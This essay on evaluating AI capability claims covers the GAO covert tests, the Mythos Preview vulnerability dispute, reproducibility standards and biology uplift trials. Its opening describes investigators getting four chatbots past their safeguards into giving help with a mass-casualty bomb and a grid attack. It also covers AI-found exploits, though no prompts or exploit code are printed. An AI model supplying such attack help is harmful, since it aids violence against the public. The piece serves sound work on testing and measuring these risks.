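On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for the US Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert tests it ran that spring on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to the report, all four gave GAO's investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two helped with a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two with an attack on the electrical grid. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, called the threat from AI "no longer theoretical" and promised hearings, as Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

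*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in more detail. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the two scenarios. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and began with prepared prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on every chatbot. The investigators then improvised, using common ways of getting past safeguards, and paid for better accounts on three of the four services. Each test was to end when the chatbot produced something potentially feasible or after 24 working hours, and all took less than 12.

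GAO did more to check the output than many claimants do. It consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials in shops, and visited suggested locations. It did not build or attack anything, and it acknowledges it could not verify every step.

These checks support the claim that the plans were feasible, but they don't show how much the chatbots contributed. GAO makes one comparison on that point. It concedes that the information was not new, but says that the chatbots could turn it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If GAO is right, that is a real capability gain, because published facts are of little use to somebody who can't find them or fit them together. By Mitchell's account, the CJS scale also counts a material saving of time, expertise or resources.

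However, the "weeks or months" figure is the least supported part of the claim. GAO's public summary doesn't give a source for it or describe a team that attempted the same plans without AI. It may be an expert's estimate, but experts can misjudge how long a determined amateur with a search engine would need. The 12 hours may also understate how long a real novice would take with AI, because investigators posing as novices may be better at recognising a useful answer and asking the next question.

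OpenAI's reply raises another doubt about the baseline. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three did not meet its current policy. If that count is right, most of the responses GAO collected from ChatGPT were either refusals or answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, and a search engine could probably have supplied much of what was in those answers. But someone can combine harmless answers into a harmful plan, so a comparison should grade the finished plans, not the individual answers.

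The tests can't rank the chatbots either. Each was tested once, on one scenario, and GAO has not published which company's product produced which plan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. In the same article, Kevin Walsh of GAO concludes more modestly that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them. The evidence supports this well, because the safeguards responded in every test and the investigators still got past them.

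GAO could have tested its claim about time with little extra work, because it already had a task, a time limit and experts to judge the result. It could have asked other investigators to make the same kinds of plan with a search engine, under the same time limit, and had the experts grade all the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. The second group would have had to turn off the AI-written answers that search engines now provide, because otherwise they would have been using AI too.

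### What a fair comparison holds equal

To find out whether Q adds anything to what R, the older model, can already do, a tester should have both models attempt all 30 flaws that had no known published exploit, and use the same rule for what counts as a success. Testing R only on the 11 flaws that Q exploited would miss any of the other 19 that R could exploit.

The models also need the same hints, and the tester should settle on these before seeing either model's answers. If Q can use tools to run code and search the web, R must be able to as well. A scaffold written for Q may not suit R, so a careful tester will put as much effort into adapting one for R as went into Q's. Budget is harder to equalise because a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. An attacker would probably care most about money and time, so it makes sense to give both models the same amount of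 each and report the number of tokens separately.

If each model gets one attempt per flaw, the tester can compare them flaw by flaw. Suppose R exploits 7 flaws, and Q exploits those 7 and 4 others. If the models were equally good, each of the 4 flaws on which they differ would be like a coin toss, and Q would win all 4 by luck one time in 16. The result suggests that Q is better, but a tester who wants to be confident needs more flaws or repeated attempts, and must give both models the same number of attempts.

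When people work with the tools, those using Q and those working without it also have to be similarly skilled. A researcher who has watched Q solve a problem can't attempt it without Q for comparison, because the researcher already knows the answer. Someone else of similar ability has to attempt it, with the same time and the same access to everything except Q. If Q helps an expert finish an hour sooner but doesn't help a novice, the tester should report both results, because an average would hide the difference.

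## Repeating the result under the same conditions

Suppose one tester finds that Q exploits 11 of the 30 flaws and R only 7. The tester may have made a mistake, been lucky or left something out of the write-up, so other people will want to repeat the test. In a replication, someone other than the claimant repeats the test under conditions similar enough to compare the results. The term covers three exercises, each used to answer a different question.

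A rerun uses the claimant's own tasks, prompts and scaffold on the same model version. It can expose an invented or mistaken result, and it shows how much the success rate varies by chance. But it also repeats any faults in the original test, so a grader that passed false exploits the first time will pass them again.

In a rebuild, the second team writes its own prompts and scaffold from the claimant's description. If the rebuild reproduces the result, the result doesn't depend on a detail only the claimant had. If it fails, the team can't easily tell whether the claim is false or the description is incomplete.

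A fresh-task test measures the same ability on new tasks, for example by giving Q file-server flaws that were not in the original test. A general claim, such as "Q is good at exploiting file servers", needs this kind of evidence. If Q fails, that does not show that the original result was wrong, because the new tasks may be harder.

The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Mythos Preview is one of the best-documented cases. The developer made the claim and outsiders checked it, which reverses the usual roles when a capability is discovered after release, but the difficulties are the same.

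### What Anthropic claimed

On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They work at Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in an impressive result.

Their scaffold was simple. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, started an agent, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. They had each agent focus on a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. The agent could run the program to test its guesses. At the end, another copy of the model read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

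The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, and it also produced several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. With no human help after the first request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker full control of a server.

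They also compared models on writing exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the new model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit for any of them.

Anthropic said it had found thousands more serious flaws, over 99% of them unpatched, but withheld the details. As evidence of quality, it cited 198 reports that human experts had reviewed. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

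Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that this figure omits how often the model flagged sound code. The objection is fair for the thousands of unreviewed findings. For memory errors, however, Anthropic used a standard tool that detects the error when the program runs, and errors detected this way are seldom false alarms.

### Giving other models the same bugs

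Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, so most could not rerun Anthropic's tests. Several security companies instead tested whether other models could find the bugs Anthropic had described. Those tests help show how exceptional Mythos Preview was, but they don't establish whether Anthropic's results were real.

Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws that competes with what Anthropic was offering. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports a test in which eight models, mostly small and cheap, each received the one faulty FreeBSD function and a note that its input came from the network. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one model explained it completely, although the prompt told the models to consider what happens when a counter wraps around, which is the least obvious part of the problem. Another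 model classified the code as secure.

Soon after Fort published the transcripts, a reader, Chase Brower, showed that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs but recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18. Three of the models called both versions vulnerable every time, so their verdict on the faulty version is no evidence that the code was faulty, even if some of them described the error correctly.

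Fort concedes that his results are an upper bound on how these models would do in a full search, because he gave them the right function, and that he did not test working exploits. His experiment shows that small models can often recognise a flaw somebody else has located, but not that they could have located it themselves in a large program.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, removed the hints. It ran each of five models eight times on each bug, first with the whole file and then with only the faulty function. With the whole file, no run gave a fully correct account of either bug. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD bug, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in 2 of 8 runs.

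The models did much better when given only the function. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, a Chinese model, each explained the OpenBSD flaw fully in one run of eight. Semgrep nevertheless concluded that none of its models could find the two bugs without "extremely revealing hints". Its tables support only the weaker claim that these models seldom found the bugs when they had to read a whole file. Semgrep also has an interest in this conclusion, because it recommends using conventional software to narrow down the code before a model reads it.

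A third security company, Vidoc Security, reached a conclusion closer to Fort's. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Vidoc tested the patched cases with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and found that the "key building blocks" were already public, though using them reliably remained hard.

### New code: curl and Firefox

Two software projects provided fresh tasks for testing the real model. The first was curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got access to Mythos Preview, so someone else ran it on the code and sent him the report. He describes the scan in posts collected under daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

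The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. He has no rival scanner to sell, though he writes that he takes criticism of curl personally.

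The usual reply, that the earlier tools had left little to find, is only partly right. Stenberg says the first tools had the easier bugs, but by late May daniel.haxx.se listed twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting curl's next release, when the Mythos scan had contributed one. Some of the others may have been in code that the scan did not cover, but probably not all. So a single scan missed bugs that were there to find, and its result is weak evidence about what a thousand runs would have found.

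Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model identified 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had found 22, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Mozilla had to fix these bugs at its own expense, which makes it a more credible source than a vendor, though it had early access from Anthropic and likes to show that Firefox is secure. The 271 bugs are strong evidence that Mythos Preview finds many real flaws, but weaker evidence that it finds twelve times as many as Opus 4.6, because Mozilla built its own scaffold between the two scans and connected it to the company's systems for testing and sorting bugs. Mozilla says that swapping models in this setup is trivial, so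 it could run both on the same code with the same budget, which would be a much better comparison than the ratio of 271 to 22.

The Firefox count doesn't test Anthropic's claim about exploits. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity based on the kind of crash it causes, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check it. An attacker also usually needs several bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence.

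Semgrep later tested models on another fresh task, which was to find flaws that let one user reach another user's data by changing an identifier in a request. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. Semgrep warns that it graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and that Mythos was looking for many types of flaw at once. The low rank may therefore reflect the set-up, but it is a reason not to assume that results on memory errors apply to every kind of flaw.

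### Counting the findings

Anthropic's later figures are a better test of its April claims than the 198 reports were. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

So exact agreement on severity was at most 62.4% in this larger group, compared with 89% in April. The two groups may have contained different mixes of bugs, but the April figure was evidently a poor guide to the rest. Most of the findings were real, but the model often overrated their severity.

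| | Count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by all Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

These counts come from Anthropic (2026), which pays the outside firms. The 94.2% can't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms prioritize findings that look serious. It also can't be credited to Mythos Preview alone. Some of the reported flaws went to maintainers without outside review.

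The rate also depends on what counts as a real finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Stenberg's team rejected three of the five curl findings because curl's documentation already covered the behaviour, but a reviewing firm might have confirmed some of them. In the Firefox scan with Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted all 112 reports as true positives, though only 22 were security bugs.

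Critics can also choose unhelpful denominators. About five months after the launch, the security firm VulnCheck (2026) calculated that maintainers had fixed 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%, but most of those findings had never reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,300 that had, maintainers had fixed about 9%, and the rest may be unfixed more because volunteers lack time than because of the bugs themselves. More usefully, VulnCheck observed that some patches came out before Anthropic sent its report, so those findings were real but not new. AISLE, for instance, had already found and fixed one of the OpenSSL flaws.

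Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, which resolves much of the disagreement. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was unsure whether the model was also ahead at finding flaws, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending.

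| Claim about Mythos Preview | Outside evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It finds many real flaws | Mozilla's 271 bugs, the outside firms' reviews | Well supported |
| It finds flaws that earlier models could not | For: Semgrep's whole-file test. Against: the curl scan and, more weakly, Fort's test | Unsettled, because hints and budgets differed |
| It writes exploits much better than earlier models | ExploitGym and Epoch AI's combined index | Well supported, though Anthropic supported the development of two of the benchmarks |

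If the decision to restrict the model rested on exploits, the companies that re-identified its bugs were mostly testing a different claim.

### Why a true result may fail to repeat

Some of the argument arose because people tested different models under the same name. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports AISI's first results, which were for an early version of the model. That version completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but got stuck in Cooling Tower, an industrial exercise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

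OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester would have found it equal to the early version of Mythos Preview but behind the launch version. Epoch AI thinks this difference between versions explains why some people saw no advantage for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. They may have been right about the version they had in mind.

Random variation makes even this comparison uncertain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still lead by three or more successes about 18% of the time. The evidence that the newer version was better also includes results on Cooling Tower and other benchmarks.

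Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. Because of Fable 5's new classifier, anyone who repeated Amazon's technique in July would almost always have failed, whether or not it had worked in June. A careless tester might also have recorded the fallback model's answer as Fable 5's. Repeating the test under the same conditions requires the old safeguards, which only the developer can restore.

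Elicitation may also be weaker when a test is repeated. When AISI measures trends, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold, and it says that both understate what the models can do. This setup is sensible for comparing models over the years, but not for checking somebody else's successful result.

A secret scaffold causes a similar problem. A company may report that Q exploits half of a set of flaws without releasing the software it ran Q in. If outsiders build their own version and Q exploits only a tenth of the flaws, the difference may only mean that the company's engineers are better. The claim would then be true of Q inside the company's scaffold, but other people could not yet reproduce it.

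### How many failures are informative

Suppose Q succeeds in 5% of attempts and a second team tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, all ten will fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, even though the original claim is true.

To find how many attempts are enough, choose the largest acceptable chance α of missing a real ability and solve (1 − *p*)^*k* ≤ α for *k*. Taking logarithms gives

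*k* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. With *p* = 0.05 and α = 0.05, *k* must be at least 58.4, so the team needs 59 attempts. Reducing α to 0.01 raises this to 90 attempts. For small *p* and α = 0.05, the required number is close to 3/*p*.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed to bring that chance to 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
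| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Fewer failures are still some evidence against the claim. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that Q succeeds 5% of the time and that it can't do the task at all. If Q does succeed 5% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures lower the probability that Q has the ability from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 1), or about 37%. After 59 failures, the probability is below 5%. Ten failures are only a mild reason for doubt, so a headline that the claim "failed to replicate" would be misleading.

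Semgrep ran each model only eight times, which is too few to rule out a low success rate. A model that explains the OpenBSD flaw in 5% of whole-file runs would miss it in all eight about 66% of the time. With a 30% success rate, that would still happen about 6% of the time.

Rare successes can be expensive to check. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw as serious as Anthropic's best one in OpenBSD, a second team would need about 3,000 runs without a success to cast serious doubt on that rate. At Anthropic's cost of up to $20 per run, those runs could cost as much as $60,000. The team could save money by searching only the file that contains the flaw, but it would then be testing an easier task.

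The formula assumes that the second team has matched the original conditions. If its scaffold can't run the program, for example, 59 failures are poor evidence about Q. The team can check for this kind of problem by including a task on which the claimant reports near-certain success. If the team fails that task too, its set-up is probably at fault.

### Publishing enough without publishing a recipe

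The material most useful for repeating a result is often the most dangerous to publish. For example, publishing a working exploit and the prompt that produced it would let anyone check the claim about Q, but also attack unpatched servers.

With software, waiting usually helps. Anthropic promised to publish details within 135 days of reporting a flaw, and in the meantime published hashes of its reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing even one letter gives a different string. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that the text hasn't changed. By November, Anthropic's ledger of these hashes had 7,349 entries.

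A matching hash shows that Anthropic had the text of the report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or that the model found it unaided. Once the report is public, others can rerun the exploit on the old software, but they still can't rerun the search without the model. Publication also spoils the flaw as a test for future models.

Someone trustworthy has to check claims about dangerous biological capabilities in private. Waiting doesn't solve the problem, because no software update can make a dangerous laboratory procedure harmless.

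Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose rules for this at NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. They want each paper to list its safety claims, the materials needed to evaluate each one, and the level of disclosure it requests:

- **Public:** the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version are available to everyone, and the claim gets full scientific weight. This is the default.
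- **Controlled:** publication would create a material risk, so a confidential panel or approved auditors see the materials, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for the omissions. The claim counts as strong but qualified.
- **Restricted:** even confidential review is impossible. The paper may mention the claim as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

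Reviewers would check the chosen level because a company could otherwise avoid scrutiny by calling its materials dangerous. The proposal mainly addresses claims that a model is safe, but it also covers any paper that reports a test for dangerous abilities such as autonomous hacking. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as an example. Anthropic had published a long technical report and AISI had tested the model, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the claims that mattered for safety.

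The restricted level is a sound rule for scientific papers because it removes the reward for making strong claims on secret evidence, but it would be a bad rule for warnings. If a researcher can't show anyone the evidence that Q helps with a pathogen, a conference can reasonably decline the paper, but Q's developer should still investigate. Conferences are also too slow for most claims made after a model's release. Fort's test appeared within two days of Anthropic's announcement and Semgrep's within ten, both on company websites that no reviewer controls.

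STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is quicker to apply because it covers only what a report must contain. The report must give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It must also state what result would have shown the conclusion to be false, and whether the testers wrote that down beforehand. Stating the model version would have prevented much of the confusion over Mythos Preview.

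The standard was written for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but its makers expect it to extend easily to tests of hacking ability. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, they recommend giving it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report.

STREAM covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could describe a bad test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the model version or the scaffold is private. In that case, the third party's statement is the nearest substitute for replication, and it is much stronger evidence if that party ran the test than if it only read the documents.

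## Evidence that people gain from the model

A faithful repeat of Q's result would still be evidence only about the model. People using the model may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in its answers or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. Researchers measure how much a model helps people through experiments called human uplift studies, and most of the published ones concern biology.

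### How an uplift study works

The largest study in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is a good guide to the method. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks of summer 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

A study starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause what harm, and how. Hong and colleagues considered a novice, working without human help, who wants to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. Researchers can't recruit real bioterrorists, so they look for people with similar skills. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

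An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. If people had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might have picked AI, and the effect of their motivation would have looked like an effect of the models. With random assignment, the groups initially differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

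The second group, the control group, had ordinary tools such as search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, while firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Four of its members later admitted to getting occasional help from AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. One expected more cheating in uplift studies than in drug trials, where the control group can't easily get the drug.

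The task has to be a safe substitute for the dangerous one. Participants grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a harmless virus that makes cells glow. They did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker might find harder than the biology.

Staff scored the samples without knowing which group they came from. Participants, however, know whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may account for part of any effect. The analysis compares the groups on an outcome that the researchers chose in advance, which here was completing all three core tasks.

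### What the biology trials found

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Some secondary outcomes favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the controls. The P value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI had no effect, was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a P value of 0.025. Quoting only this second comparison could produce an alarming headline, but it is weaker evidence because AI may have influenced who stayed to the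 end, so the groups may no longer be comparable despite random assignment.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so their best guess is a modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of practical virology, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%.

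The paper describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. An increase from 5% to 17% makes accuracy about 3.4 times as high. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 figure. The trial was also less strictly randomised than the laboratory one, because the ten participants who worked on the question sets alternated between having AI and not having it.

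A likely reason the computer trial found a much larger gain from AI is that a correct answer completes a computer task, whereas a novice in a laboratory still has to carry it out by hand. Better models can't explain the difference, because both trials offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI also often scored lower than the models did alone, so they were not getting the full benefit of the models.

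In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a smaller study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product for three and two of them respectively. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least as large in its favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any real difference.

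### Trials behind developers' safeguards

Developers' own trials mostly ask people to write a plan, which is quicker and safer than laboratory work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

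*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of earlier trials in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The table lists no confidence interval or significance test for these ratios. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help with CBRN weapons. This is a much lower standard than proof that the model does help.

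The trial's threshold is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so a plan would have to score 125% to reach the threshold. The scale may go above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish the scoring rules. Ho and Berg still think the precaution was largely justified.

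Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model, with 527 people who had little scientific training. Some planned with the model from the start, some planned without it, and some got it only on the second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

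By this rule, the model gave material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and in a retest it no longer crossed the threshold. In the chemical part, experts judged 69% of the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's, but people's plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. A test of the model's answers alone would not have shown that.

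Later trials compare new models with older ones. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which people wrote a virology protocol. They made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Differences of about one error could easily be chance, since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, but Mythos Preview may well be the most helpful of the three.

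| Trial | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of laboratory work | 153 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without; risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Three-day laboratory task | 10 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Biology tasks on a computer | 57 | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Weapon acquisition plan, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Score 2.53 times as high with AI; no interval listed |
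| Attack plans, Amazon's biological part | 139 | No material uplift |

### The gap in hacking

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of hacking on the scale of the biology ones. In 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model helped people hack, but models have improved enormously since then. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed in 2025, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that its simulated networks might not be realistic enough. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice for almost a year and compares the novice's results with those of 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. With one participant and no random assignment, the study can describe how a novice learns to use an AI tool but can't measure uplift.

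The gap is surprising, because hacking should be easier to study than biology. A tester can copy a vulnerable server, let people attack the copy, and have a program check whether they got in. To test the claim about Q, a team could give junior programmers a day to break into the file server. Half would use Q, and the other half would use a search engine, a scanner and the older model R.

For some hacking claims, though, a human trial would add little. Mythos Preview wrote its FreeBSD exploit with no human help after the first request. If a model can do the whole task from a one-sentence request, nearly anyone with access to it can do the task too. A trial would then mainly test whether people could find a target and make use of the break-in.

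### How many people a study needs

The power of a study is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To compare success rates of *p*₁ without the model and *p*₂ with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. If the success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the first factor is 7.85, the second is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the divisor is 0.01. This gives 197, so a study needs about 200 people in each group.

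| Success rate without and with the model | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 325 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 715 |
| 10% and 50% | 17 | 28 |
| 1% and 5% | 282 | 467 |

A laboratory trial with 400 people would be large. Hong and colleagues scheduled 156 hours for each participant, so 400 people would spend more than 60,000 hours on a trial of that length.

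The table also shows why their trial was inconclusive. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and at those rates about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. The tasks proved far harder, and at the control group's actual success rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tasks can also be too easy. At Los Alamos, most of the control group eventually finished, which left little room for AI to help.

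In a very small group, one person's score can determine the average. If nine of ten people score 0 and the tenth scores 60, the mean is 6.

### Stricter statistics or richer description

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift studies to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. Researchers normally guard most carefully against false alarms, but here it may be worse to miss a real danger. They propose that a study should:

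- name the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement
- recruit enough people for at least 95% power to detect it
- register its methods in advance, if necessary in a confidential archive run by a government AI institute
- use an equivalence test before anyone claims that a model makes no important difference.

They would also test the model working alone, to see whether people add anything to its output or merely pass it on.

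An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model had no effect. A small study will often find no significant difference even when the effect is large, so that result is poor evidence of safety. Researchers can instead use an equivalence test, which measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were at least as large as the smallest one of concern. They run it by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within limits they set beforehand.

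This gives a more useful answer than "not significant" for the eight-week trial. The 95% interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.62, and the 90% interval is narrower, so the trial rules out a fivefold rise in the number of novices who finish, but not a doubling. People who have thought about the harm should set the limits, and fivefold seems too lenient for a pandemic pathogen. If a thousand people attempted the work and 66 would have succeeded without the model, even a doubling would add another 66.

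Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes can hide a real danger. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so at the usual level of 0.05, each of 20 outcomes needs a P value below 0.0025. Gupta and colleagues used this correction in their trial. In a table, they list a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 people as finding at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correction. But with no correction, 20 independent tests of a useless model have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues would report results both with and without the correction. Choosing one main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem.

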